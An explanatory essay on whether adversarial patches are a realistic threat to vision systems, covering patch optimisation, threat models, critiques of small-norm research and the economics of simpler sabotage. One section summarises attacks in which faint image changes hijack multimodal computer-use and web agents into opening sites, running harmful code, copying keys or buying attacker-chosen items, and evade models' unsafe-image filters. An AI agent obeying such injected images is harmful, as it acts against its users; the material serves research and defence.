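# Are adversarial patches a realistic threat to deployed vision systems?

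## What an adversarial patch is and what a threat model specifies

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, on a sticker, poster or screen, computed to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer when the pattern is in view. It covers only one region of the scene. Patches are one kind of adversarial example, which is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the idea to 2004, when researchers got past spam filters by altering the text of e-mails. The name came about ten years later, when Szegedy and colleagues found that image-recognition networks fail on changes that people can barely notice. Patches followed in 2017 and did not need to be hard to see.

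### How a classifier turns pixels into a label

An image classifier is a model that gives one label to a whole image. It receives the image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue), usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which combines them using weights set during training. The last layer produces one score for each class. A final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Models trained on ImageNet, the photo collection used in most of the experiments below, choose among 1,000 classes, including "banana" and "toaster".

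Training uses gradients, which measure how much, and in which direction, a small change to each of the model's weights would change its error. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and instead calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the model's score for "toaster". Repeatedly changing the pixels in small steps that raise this score will often make the model classify a picture of a banana as a toaster.

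With no limit on the changes, those steps could simply repaint the picture, so the early work imposed one. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, write the traditional problem like this:

$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; \log P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\hat{x}$ the altered one, and $\hat{y}$ the class the attacker wants. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that this particular norm lets every pixel change, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. A typical limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 256-level scale that image files use for each colour. Other norms count the changed pixels or measure the straight-line distance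 between the two images. A change within such a limit is called a small-norm perturbation.

The formula assumes that the attacker can set the value of every pixel. Someone standing in front of a camera cannot do that, and may have no reason to keep the change small.

### The universal patch

Brown and colleagues at Google replaced the limit on how much an attacker can change an image with a limit on where. The attacker can give the pixels inside the patch any colour but leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

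The computation starts from a blank or random pattern. The program takes a photograph from a training set, turns and resizes the pattern at random, and pastes it over a random part of the photograph. It then reads off the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. It does this for many photographs and many placements, averages the results, and uses the gradient of that average to adjust the pattern's pixels. Then it starts again with the adjusted pattern. In symbols:

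$$\text{choose } p \text{ to maximise} \quad S(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x})\big], \quad \text{where } \hat{x} = A(p, x, l, t)$$

The patch $p$ is chosen to maximize its average score, $S(p)$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random draws of an image $x$ from the training set $X$, a transformation $t$ (a rotation and a scale) from the range $T$, and a location $l$ from the range $L$. The operator $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it onto the image at that location, producing the altered image $\hat{x}$. $P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x})$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class for the altered image. Because the logarithm falls steeply as a probability nears zero, a patch that works very well on a few images but fails on the rest gets a poor average score.

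The averaging over $t$ comes from a method called expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues had used it to 3D-print objects that fooled classifiers from many angles, including a turtle that a model labelled a rifle. Brown and colleagues added the average over images, which makes the patch universal. An attacker can compute it once, without knowing what else will be in the scene, and share it for others to print.

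*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) shows how much the averaging matters. The experiment used small squares, covering about 2% of the picture, to fool the Inception v3 classifier. A square fitted to one image and one position usually produced the chosen label with high confidence, but moving it by a single pixel brought the original label back. Squares computed with a new image and a new position at every step, in colours that a real image can hold, made the target class the top answer in 74.1% of trials on images not used in the computation. Success depended heavily on the target class, with "baseball" working on almost every kind of picture and "volcano" on few.

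Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, found that a patch computed by averaging over many rotations is somewhat weaker at each one. Of all the factors they varied, the patch's size in the image had the largest effect on whether the attack succeeded.

### The toaster demonstration

In the best-known test, Brown and colleagues tried to make five ImageNet classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) label images as "toaster". In the white-box condition, where the attack is computed with full knowledge of the target model, they computed and tested the patch on the same model or on all five together. In the black-box condition, where the attack is computed without access to the target model, they computed the patch on four models and tested it on the fifth. They used an ordinary picture of a toaster as the control.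 At each of several sizes, they pasted each patch digitally into 400 test images at random positions.

By Karmon and colleagues' account, the patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time in the white-box condition. A version disguised as a tie-dye peace sign needed about 35%. The picture of a real toaster did much worse than the computed patches.

The researchers then printed the patch on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 was one of the five models used to compute the patch, so this famous result is white-box. The researchers also tested the patch on a phone app called Demitasse, which it was not designed to fool. The app sometimes gave wrong results, but only when the patch filled a large part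 of the picture.

In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) later measured the gap between known and unknown models on a larger scale. They computed ten patches, each with its own target class, on three classifiers together. Each patch covered about 5% of the image, and they pasted all ten into 5,000 test images.

| Classifier | Used to compute the patches? | Correct label, no patch | Correct label, with patch | Attacker's label, with patch |
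|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet18 | yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | no | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | no | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | no | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| Three models trained to resist small-norm perturbations | no | 53.5–64.1% | 38.5–49.5% | 0.3–0.5% |

The patches seldom produced the attacker's chosen label on models the attacker did not have. They still lowered the accuracy of the three standard models by 20 to 28 percentage points, so an attacker who would accept any error did far better than one who needed a particular error. The three classifiers used to make the patches are small and fairly old, and patches made with better-chosen classifiers might have transferred better to other models. The patches were all pasted onto images digitally, and *REAP* (2023),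 a benchmark of patches on traffic signs, found that success in simple digital simulations does not predict success in practice.

### Classifiers, detectors and trackers

Brown and colleagues argue that a sticker can determine the label of a picture that also contains a banana because a classifier must choose a single label even when a picture holds several things. In their account, the classifier learns to pick the most prominent one, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. When they traced which pixels would have to change to undo the error, much of the change often fell outside the patch.

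The patch works partly because the classifier gives each image a single label, and many products do not work with single labels. An object detector, for example, finds, boxes and labels several objects in an image. Brown and colleagues expected that a detector would label their patch a toaster and still recognise everything else. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues tried the original patch on two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, and it fooled neither. Faster R-CNN evaluates about 20,000 candidate regions in each image separately, so a patch in one corner leaves most of the results unchanged.

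Patches can also fool detectors, but they have to be computed against detectors. Liu and colleagues made one that cut Faster R-CNN's mean average precision, a standard score for finding and labelling objects correctly, from 75.1% to below 1%. They also reported that such patches transferred almost perfectly between the two detectors. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that the method let pixel values go outside the range an image can hold, so no one could have printed or displayed the patch. They repeated the test on YOLOv3 with pixel values kept within that range. At the confidence threshold normal for live video, the detector scored 40.9% with no patch and 26.8% with a corrected version of Liu and colleagues' patch. Lee and Kolter's own patch, computed with a different objective, lowered the score to 7.2% without covering the objects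 that the detector missed. As with classifiers, knowing the model helps an attacker a lot. In *APRICOT* (2019), a study of patches against detectors, most patches worked much better on the model they were computed against than on others.

Detectors can make kinds of errors that classifiers cannot. A hiding attack stops the detector from detecting a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. Many products also use a tracker, software that links detections in successive video frames into one continuing object. A tracker can keep track of a pedestrian whom the detector misses for a frame or two, and it can ignore an object that appears in only one frame.

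Surveillance systems and self-driving cars mostly rely on detectors, often followed by trackers, so the toaster result alone does not show that they are vulnerable. That result is a model-level success, meaning that the model's output is wrong on one or more frames. System-level success is stricter because it requires the whole product to display or do the wrong thing at a moment when it matters.

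### Goal, knowledge and available actions

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim that a system is secure or insecure is hard to test, because some attackers will always be strong enough to break the system and others too weak.

The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack, like the toaster). With a detector, the attacker may want to hide a person or make the detector report a stop sign that isn't there.

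Carlini and colleagues point out that research often assumes, without saying so, that the attacker can write directly into the model's input. Under the patch threat model, the attacker can only place an object where the camera will see it, and cannot change the camera, the software or the rest of the scene. But the object may look as strange as the attacker likes.

Threat models have more terms for the attacker's knowledge than for anything else. A black-box attack is one made without knowledge of the target model's internals, and the two main kinds are transfer attacks and query attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a surrogate model and hopes that it also works on the target. In a query attack, the attacker submits inputs to the target and uses its answers to improve the example step by step. Some query attacks need the model's confidence scores,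 and others need only its final label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that recent query methods typically need under 1,000 queries when the attacker can feed images straight to the model. According to *Black-Box Optimization*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, query attacks are generally weaker than white-box attacks but need far less access, and the victim may be monitoring the queries.

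Definitions of a black-box attack vary. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, calls query attacks "gray-box" because the model's answers reveal something about it. NIST follows the older usage and classifies both query and transfer attacks as black-box.

Most of the striking results in this field are white-box because security engineers assume that the attacker knows the system's design. This is a sound rule for testing a defence, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. But a white-box success rate is therefore a worst case, and a poor estimate of what an outsider could achieve with a printed patch and no knowledge of the design.

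### Three questions inside the word "realistic"

A threat model describes a hypothetical attacker. Serban and colleagues note that whether such an attacker exists is a separate issue. People who call patches a realistic threat may be answering any of three questions.

Whether adversarial patches are a realistic threat depends on three questions. The first is whether a person with ordinary access and equipment could produce a patch that fools a model through a camera. The second is whether the patch would work on a product. That depends on the product's own model, which the attacker may never have seen, and on everything the product does with the model's output. The third is whether anyone would choose to use a patch. Even a feasible and effective attack may go unused if nobody gains from it or if an easier method does the same job.

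NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* separates an adversary's capability from the adversary's intent, and the likelihood that someone starts an attack from the likelihood that the attack does harm.

For the toaster sticker, the answer to the first question is clearly yes, though the researchers knew how the classifier worked. The only evidence from this work on the second question is the phone app, where the result was weak. On the third, there is only a hypothetical case. In the workshop version of their paper, Brown and colleagues imagined a smuggler sticking a patch on an object to fool an airport system that looks for weapons and laptops. The smuggler would at least have something to gain, but the most common example in the research literature is an attacker who makes a self-driving car misread a road sign. Carlini and colleagues use this example too, and they note in a footnote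 that real adversaries may have little financial motive to do it.

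## Whether any real attacker is limited to invisible changes

For several years, most research on defending image classifiers assumed an attacker who makes changes too small to see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked who that attacker might be. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped start the research that the paper criticises. If Gilmer and colleagues are right that no such attacker exists, a visible patch is at least closer to what a real attacker would do.

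### The argument, premise by premise

Gilmer and colleagues use the broad definition of an adversarial example, which does not require the input to resemble an image the model handles correctly. A photograph with a sticker in it qualifies, and so does an image a spammer draws from scratch.

They also hold that anyone who claims to make a system more secure has to state a threat model and name at least one real product or service where the attacker it describes makes sense. The threat model should also specify whether the attacker or the defender moves first, because a defender who has already seen the attacker's images can train a model on them.

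They then describe the rules that well over fifty papers shared, often without stating them. The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the same source as the test data and looks for the small-norm perturbation that does the most damage.

Gilmer and colleagues compared these rules with the scenarios that papers gave as motivation (altered stop signs, malware, face recognition, number plates and cheques) and found that none fitted. A malware author, for example, has no reason to start from a randomly chosen malicious program and alter only a few of its features, since any program that runs and does the damage will do. Similarly, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

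The rules also allow an attacker to change nothing. Every model misclassifies some ordinary images, so an attacker can submit unaltered ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, and many made it easier by lowering the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

They conclude from this that researchers should either study attackers with more freedom or give a reason other than security for studying small changes. A failed search for examples cannot prove that none exists, and they describe their own scenarios as rough sketches. But people with access to real products later reached the same view. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on a full-access security test of deployed systems with millions of users. It reports that most relevant attackers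 could not make small changes to a model's input, and that nothing would confine those attackers to small changes anyway.

### Five kinds of attacker freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit to the model, specifically whether they have to start from a given image and what the result has to look like to a person.

| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
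|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Entering a guarded area despite being on a face-recognition blacklist |
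| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the necessary content | Spam, which must deliver its advertisement, and malware, which must still work |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen. Their viewers don't mind these visible changes because they want the stream to stay up. Viewers are less willing to accept such changes in compromising pictures posted to harass someone, but the harasser only has to keep the victim recognisable.

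Without guards, an attacker could wear anything. In the guarded area, a disguise has to look like a real, mostly uncovered face, because the guards watch for odd behaviour. It doesn't have to look like the attacker's own face, because the guards don't know the banned faces and so have no original to compare it with.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic attack that would succeed only if nobody could tell the altered image from the original. They found no compelling case. A less noticeable change would help the attacker in many of their examples, but it wasn't essential in any of them.

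Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether protection against small changes carries over to visible ones. They used the leading defence for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Researchers had repeatedly failed to break this defence within the limit it was designed for, a change of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background, leaving each digit and a narrow margin around it alone, the defence failed every time. They then drew a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. They describe the adversarial patch as similar in spirit to the background attack. Handwritten digits are about the easiest images in the field, so a defence that fails on them is unlikely to do better on street scenes.

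### What a norm measures

Part of the trouble is that a norm is a poor measure of what people see. Consider a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers. With three colours per pixel it has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker changes every value by the usual limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. The Euclidean (straight-line) length of the whole change is

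$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 388 \times 0.0314 \approx 12.2$$

Now suppose the attacker instead pastes in a patch that covers 5% of the image, a square about 50 pixels wide, and changes each of its 7,526 or so values by 0.5. The length is then

$$\sqrt{7{,}526} \times 0.5 \approx 43.4$$

The patch has about three and a half times the Euclidean length of the faint change, and each value it alters moves 16 times as far as the usual limit allows. Within a Euclidean length of 12.2, an attacker could change only about 590 values by 0.5, enough for a square 14 pixels wide. The patch is smaller, however, under a norm that counts altered values, because it alters a twentieth as many as the faint change.

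No choice of norm fixes this, because some changes that people hardly notice are large under every norm. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, few people would see any difference after a shift of one pixel to the right. But the shift turns one column of 224 pixels from white to black, so 672 values change by 1. The Euclidean length of that change is about 26, more than twice that of the faint change above, and the largest single change is 32 times the usual limit.

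Raising the limit doesn't help either. Among images at the same Euclidean distance from a photograph, some look almost identical to it and others look badly damaged. Whether a person notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for one, and no calculation on pixel values can account for those factors.

A small enough norm guarantees that a change is invisible, but an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has many other options that the standard rules leave out.

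### Why a physical attacker cannot set exact pixel values

A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness scale. Several steps between an attacker's design and the model's input can shift a pixel's value by more than that. A printer can reproduce only some colours, and the light in the scene brightens, dims or tints all of them. The lens blurs neighbouring points together. The sensor adds noise, and in most cameras each of its elements records only one colour, so software estimates the other two from nearby elements. The camera then adjusts exposure and colour balance, and compression removes fine detail. The product usually then resizes the picture to fit its model.

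The attacker also controls only the printed surface, so they cannot faintly change every pixel in the frame, including those that show the road, the sky and passers-by.

So a physical attacker needs contrasts strong enough to survive all this, which makes them visible. Even strong contrasts don't always survive. When Evtimov and colleagues tried physical adversarial examples on video, the model's output was close to the attacker's goal in some frames and far from it in others.

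### Reasons to study small changes anyway

One can still defend the small-norm test as a minimum requirement. An attacker who can change every pixel freely can also make small changes, so a model that fails on changes of 8/255 offers no protection against that attacker. The test is also easy to score, because a cat photograph with tiny changes still shows a cat. With larger changes, researchers would have to check whether it still does. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and two co-authors proposed the small-norm problem as a toy problem because it was easy to score, and hoped that its solutions would generalise.

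A model could fail the small-norm test and still resist a sticker, because a person with a sticker cannot make a 3% change across the whole frame. The test therefore doesn't work as a minimum requirement for patches. Passing it gives limited reassurance too, since the patches of Pintor and colleagues lowered accuracy even on models trained to resist small-norm perturbations. Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* that, after a decade of intensive research, work on constrained attackers had not led to the hoped-for defences against unconstrained ones.

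A better defence of small-norm research is that its value doesn't depend on there being a real attacker. Szegedy and colleagues, who were not writing about security, found that networks fail on barely visible changes. This raised the scientific question of how a network that labels new photographs accurately can be thrown by a change no person would notice, and what such a network has learned. Goodfellow wrote in a note added to the 2018 paper that small-norm work is useful basic research when it reveals how deep networks succeed or fail, and that it may later bear on security.

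Goodfellow also disagreed with the other authors about which errors matter. They held that a model that errs on more of its possible inputs should be easier to attack. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and transfer them between models. Errors caused by small changes often have all of these properties. On this view, a designer should weigh accuracy under attack against ordinary accuracy according to how often attacks will occur. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a model trained to resist small changes was the better choice only if attackers limited to exactly those changes were present at least 7.1% of the time.

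Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack gives the attacker better deniability and may keep working longer before anyone detects it. This matters for anything that has to stay in place, such as a sticker on a wall or a picture on a website. But an attacker who cannot make a change invisible can settle for a faint one, and will weigh the risk of discovery against the chance of success.

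Al-Maliki and colleagues describe one use where invisibility is part of the goal. People can add imperceptible changes to their own photographs before posting them, so that image generators produce unrealistic results when someone tries to manipulate the pictures. This comes very close to the top row of the table because the owner wants the photograph to look unchanged, but the person designing the adversarial example is protecting themselves.

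### Where the attacker does control the pixels

The physical objection does not apply when the attacker can send an image file. Evtimov and colleagues single out cloud services that analyse uploaded pictures, where a customer can set every pixel. They add that such a customer can also replace the whole image. Pixel control therefore makes a small-norm attack possible, but the attacker has a reason to keep the change small only if other people will see the picture.

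Attackers who target AI agents that operate a computer or web browser may be limited to invisible changes. Many of these agents take screenshots, pass them to a multimodal model (one that handles both images and text), and turn its answer into clicks and keystrokes. Anyone who can place a picture on a page the agent visits can therefore supply part of the model's input. Human visitors see the same picture, and if it looks odd, it might put them off or the site might remove it.

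In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) hid such changes in a desktop wallpaper and a social media post. They call the changes malicious image patches, but unlike the visible patches described so far, these are faint and confined to about a seventh of the screen. A change computed for a single screenshot never worked on a new one. Changes computed over many tasks and screenshots did work on unseen ones. They hijacked the agent every time when the model always chose its most likely output, and in 75% to 90% of attempts when it sampled at random. The hijacked agent opened a pornographic website or ran code that overloaded the computer's memory. A version computed on three Llama models together worked on all three but did not transfer effectively to a fourth Llama model. The researchers point out that copying an image costs nothing. If hundreds of millions of people used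 such agents, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of machines.

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker the more ordinary goal of getting a particular listing chosen. They altered one product photograph or profile picture by at most 16/255 and counted a success only if the browser clicked on it. Across 2,250 tasks in which the agent had originally picked something else, it clicked on the attacker's item 91.9% of the time. When one of the agents carried out the whole task from the user's request, it bought, booked or selected the attacker's item in 86.9% of runs. This is system-level success, which a dishonest seller has an obvious motive to seek.

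The attack depended on knowing the model. It worked in 81% to 94% of cases on models closely related to the one used to compute it, but in only 4.5% to 23.8% on models from other families. Han and colleagues also swapped the picture inside their own browser instead of uploading it to a live site, so it did not pass through any site's image processing or moderation. When they compressed the images as JPEG files, the success rate fell to 75.2%.

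An attacker who places a picture on a screen doesn't fully control the pixels that reach the model. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents run harmful commands, such as copying a private key, by placing a picture on a web page. They computed each picture using the model they attacked. In 84.5% of 600 trials the model wrote the attacker's command, in 47.0% the agent's software accepted it as an action, and in 20.3% the harmful effect occurred. They attribute part of the loss to page rendering, cropping and compression. In a separate check, the picture produced the command in 11 of 12 trials at its intended position and in none of 96 trials across eight surrounding positions.

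### How far the new results rescue the small-norm assumption

Attackers who only want a model to misread a picture don't need access to that model. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (*One Attack to Fool Them All*, 2026) computed image changes using three freely available models and tested them on ten commercial multimodal models. On average, 77.1% of the altered images led the model to describe something close to the attacker's chosen picture. Jia, Qin and colleagues (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, 2026) tested a different method in August 2026 on five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, and achieved an average success rate of 66.7%. In their tests on six older commercial models, JPEG compression lowered the success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*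 (2026) includes examples that worked through chatbots' ordinary web pages, including a picture of a panda that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all described as a dog.

A wrong description is much less serious than a hijacked purchase, but it is enough to get past an image filter. Nie and colleagues asked two commercial models to pick out unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual ones. Small changes to the pictures cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. This is the best real case for the small-norm attack, because people who post banned pictures do exist, have a motive to evade filters, and control every pixel they upload. But it belongs in the second or fourth row of the table, because the picture only has to keep its content. The uploader could also crop it, recolour it or draw lines across it.

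The seller's photograph comes closer to fitting the assumption that changes must be invisible, since visible damage would put off customers. But the seller chose the photograph, and customers have no unaltered version to compare it with. It has to look like a normal product picture, so it is a non-suspicious input.

Many of these changes are also larger than the usual 8/255, and success falls when the limit tightens. *Visual Inception* (2026), a study of attacks on AI shopping and recommendation agents, measured success and also scored stealth from 1 to 5. The stealth score was 4.5 at a limit of 4/255, 4.2 at 8/255 and 3.4 at 16/255. The success rates below come from different tasks and models, so only the trend within each row is meaningful.

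| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, six commercial models, wrong description | – | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% | – |
| Han and colleagues, retail tasks, model known | – | 73.2% | – | 93.8% | 98.9% |
| *Visual Inception*, manipulated recommendations | 61.2% | 82.3% | – | 89.7% | – |

Making changes harder to see reduces success most for attackers who don't know the model. When Nie and colleagues halved the limit on pixel changes from 16/255 to 8/255, they lost over 40% of their successes. *MIRAGE* (2026), which presents an attack on web agents designed to be hard to see, acknowledges the same trade-off between stealth and transfer to unknown models.

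The agent studies therefore make small-norm attacks plausible for people who can supply an image file, especially against open models that anyone can download, but not for someone standing in front of a camera. They also don't show that a digital attacker has to stay within the norm limit, because visible methods can work on screens too, though the results are mixed. When Han and colleagues added written instructions to a listing's text as a comparison, the agents clicked on that listing only 5% to 10% of the time. But *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports success with visible pop-ups whose wording looked harmless. Pop-ups that compromised one agent also worked on others without adjustment.

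## Whether a visible patch beats simpler sabotage

Much of the case for taking patches seriously is that an attacker can make visible changes, but a person with a can of spray paint can do that too.

### From a possible attack to a preferred one

Set out in full, the argument for patches has three premises:

1. A physical attacker can change objects in front of the camera but cannot set the numbers that reach the model.
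2. Nothing forces the attacker to make the change invisible.
3. An attacker can compute one pattern that works in scenes they have never photographed.

The conclusion is that an adversarial patch is within a physical attacker's reach.

The first two premises hold for almost anyone who can get near a camera but not near the computer behind it. The third rests on the universal patch, and the evidence for it is much stronger when the attacker knows the model. With that qualification, the argument shows only what an attacker could do. To show that patches are a threat, it also needs the premise that some attacker would choose a patch over everything else the first two premises allow.

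A person who can stick a printed patch on a road sign can also paint the sign, put a bag over it or take it down. Gilmer and colleagues warn that if an attacker can use easier options like these to reach the same goal without making the model mislabel anything, research on mislabelled inputs may be missing what matters for that system's security.

Gilmer and colleagues reject the assumption that attackers would limit themselves to invisibly small changes, because a real attacker would do something easier. The same argument could count against patches. A patch is easier than an invisible change, but blocking the camera's view with a bag may be easier still.

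### The economics of a stop sign

Suppose an attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign. Researchers have used computed stickers to keep vision systems from recognizing stop signs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this takes much more effort and expertise than covering the sign with a picture of a different one, putting a bag over it or knocking it down. They illustrate the point with a photograph of a stop sign that has fallen over. Knocking a sign down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model, in any light and from any angle.

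Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs even when nobody is attacking them. Signs blow over, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and detectors miss some signs that are in plain view. If a car handles a missing stop sign safely, using a patch to hide the sign achieves little. If it doesn't, an attacker can just remove the sign instead of computing a patch.

The dilemma is a good argument, but it only covers hiding attacks. A car that copes with a missing stop sign may still brake for one that appears where none should be, or misread a speed limit. The dilemma also leaves out human drivers. A missing stop sign endangers them too, and any of them can report it, but a patched sign may still be perfectly readable to them.

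Drawing on their work on deployed products, Evtimov and colleagues similarly found unsophisticated attacks more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. They recommend comparing an attack's work factor, the effort it requires, with what the attacker stands to gain. By their account, a patch requires sophisticated knowledge of both machine learning and the target model's parameters. Even attackers who knew every component of a system seldom broke it on the first attempt.

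A universal patch takes expertise to design only once, because others can then print it. But it still has to work on the model inside the target, and once it is public, the defender can train a model on it. Blocking the camera's view with a bag avoids both problems.

An attacker's choice comes down to a comparison of expected gains. Let $G$ be what the attacker gains if the attack works, $q$ the chance that it works, $c$ the cost of preparing it, $r$ the chance of getting caught and $L$ the loss that follows. Writing "patch" and "simple" for the two methods, the attacker prefers the patch when

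$$(r_{\text{simple}} - r_{\text{patch}})\,L \;>\; (q_{\text{simple}} - q_{\text{patch}})\,G + (c_{\text{patch}} - c_{\text{simple}})$$

A patch beats simpler sabotage when the expected punishment it avoids outweighs what the attacker gives up in reliability plus the extra cost of preparation. If covering the camera or sign with a bag always works and a patch works half the time, the patch has to save the attacker more than half the value of the prize. When no simple method can produce the effect the attacker wants, the patch only has to be worth its own cost and risk.

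The table compares the main ways someone might try to make automated cars ignore a stop sign. The entries on covering, removal and skill follow Gilmer and colleagues, while the entries on risk are inferences based on who would notice the sabotage.

| Method | Cost | Skill | Effect | Risk to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed patch | Printing, plus the work of computing the pattern | Machine learning and knowledge of the model, unless someone shares a working patch | Uncertain on an unknown model; people can still read the sign | Someone may see the attacker putting it up; a computed pattern is evidence of intent |
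| Covering the sign | Almost nothing | None | Certain, because no camera can see the sign; people lose it too | Passers-by notice quickly and can undo it |
| Removing the sign | Physical effort | None | Certain, for cameras and people alike | Drivers report it; human drivers may be hurt |
| Fake sign on top | Printing an ordinary picture | None | Likely, because the model has learned to recognise that picture; people may also obey it | Local drivers may spot that the sign is wrong |

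The patch's one advantage over simpler sabotage is that human drivers can still read the sign. An attacker who doesn't care about human drivers has no reason to go to the extra effort of making one.

### What people have done instead

People with a strong motive to fool image-analysing software have long used simple methods. Gilmer and colleagues note that spammers put their advertisements into pictures to get past statistical filters. Spammers also misspelled words that the filters had learned to associate with spam.

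Video pirates crop films or record them off a television screen, and they have also hidden whole films inside 360-degree videos to get past YouTube's copyright checks. Both groups' examples support the second premise, since obvious changes were good enough. But neither needed a gradient or any access to the model they were trying to beat.

Simple methods can work even when the attacker's only goal is a wrong label. A phone app called Not Hotdog judged whether a picture contained a hot dog. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for users who had fooled it and found plenty, none of whom seemed to have any special expertise. The objects it got wrong included a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, a granola bar and a traffic cone.

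Traffic cones have since become the best-documented way for an outsider to disable a self-driving car. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, members of an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel would put a cone on the bonnet of an empty robotaxi in San Francisco, and the car would stay where it was until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times over a few months in 2023 to protest against the use of the city as a testing ground.

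The method took no research. According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (2023), a few members were walking one night when they saw a cone on the bonnet of a car that seemed disabled. They tried it themselves, and it worked. Fortune (2023) reported on a video in which the group told viewers that cones are everywhere and anyone could do it.

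Neither Cruise nor Waymo, which ran the cars, answered questions about why cones stopped them. The group suspected that the cone partly blocked the lidar, a laser sensor on the roof. Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, who had studied open-source driving software, told the US public radio network NPR that such software makes cars behave as conservatively as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. Neither explanation involves a wrong label, and a car that stops because something is on its bonnet is responding to a real obstruction.

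In late 2026, Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* described a man who had blocked Waymo cars with his Toyota and traffic cones and thrown eggs at them, about 30 times since the service opened in Denver in September. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) explains that the cones trapped the cars because their software treats a cone as the edge of a no-go zone. The man's car belonged to a company that supplies vehicles to Lyft drivers, so he may have resented the competition, but nobody has established his motive. Waymo put its costs at up to about $2,000. The district attorney's office said it did not believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage, but officials were still looking into it.

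Anyone who only wants to stop a robotaxi can put a cone on its bonnet, which needs no computing and has so far carried little legal risk, so a patch would add nothing. But the people who used cones didn't mind being seen, and some of them wanted to be. One San Francisco organiser said that the group liked the cones because they made "a funny image that could captivate people". Their choice is weak evidence of what someone would do if they wanted to cause a collision or hide the attack. The record is also biased towards cones, because nobody would report a patch they hadn't noticed.

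### When a patch would be the better tool

The best reply to the stop-sign objection is that attackers have goals they cannot achieve with a bag or a cone. Five conditions might favour a patch, though some are more convincing than others.

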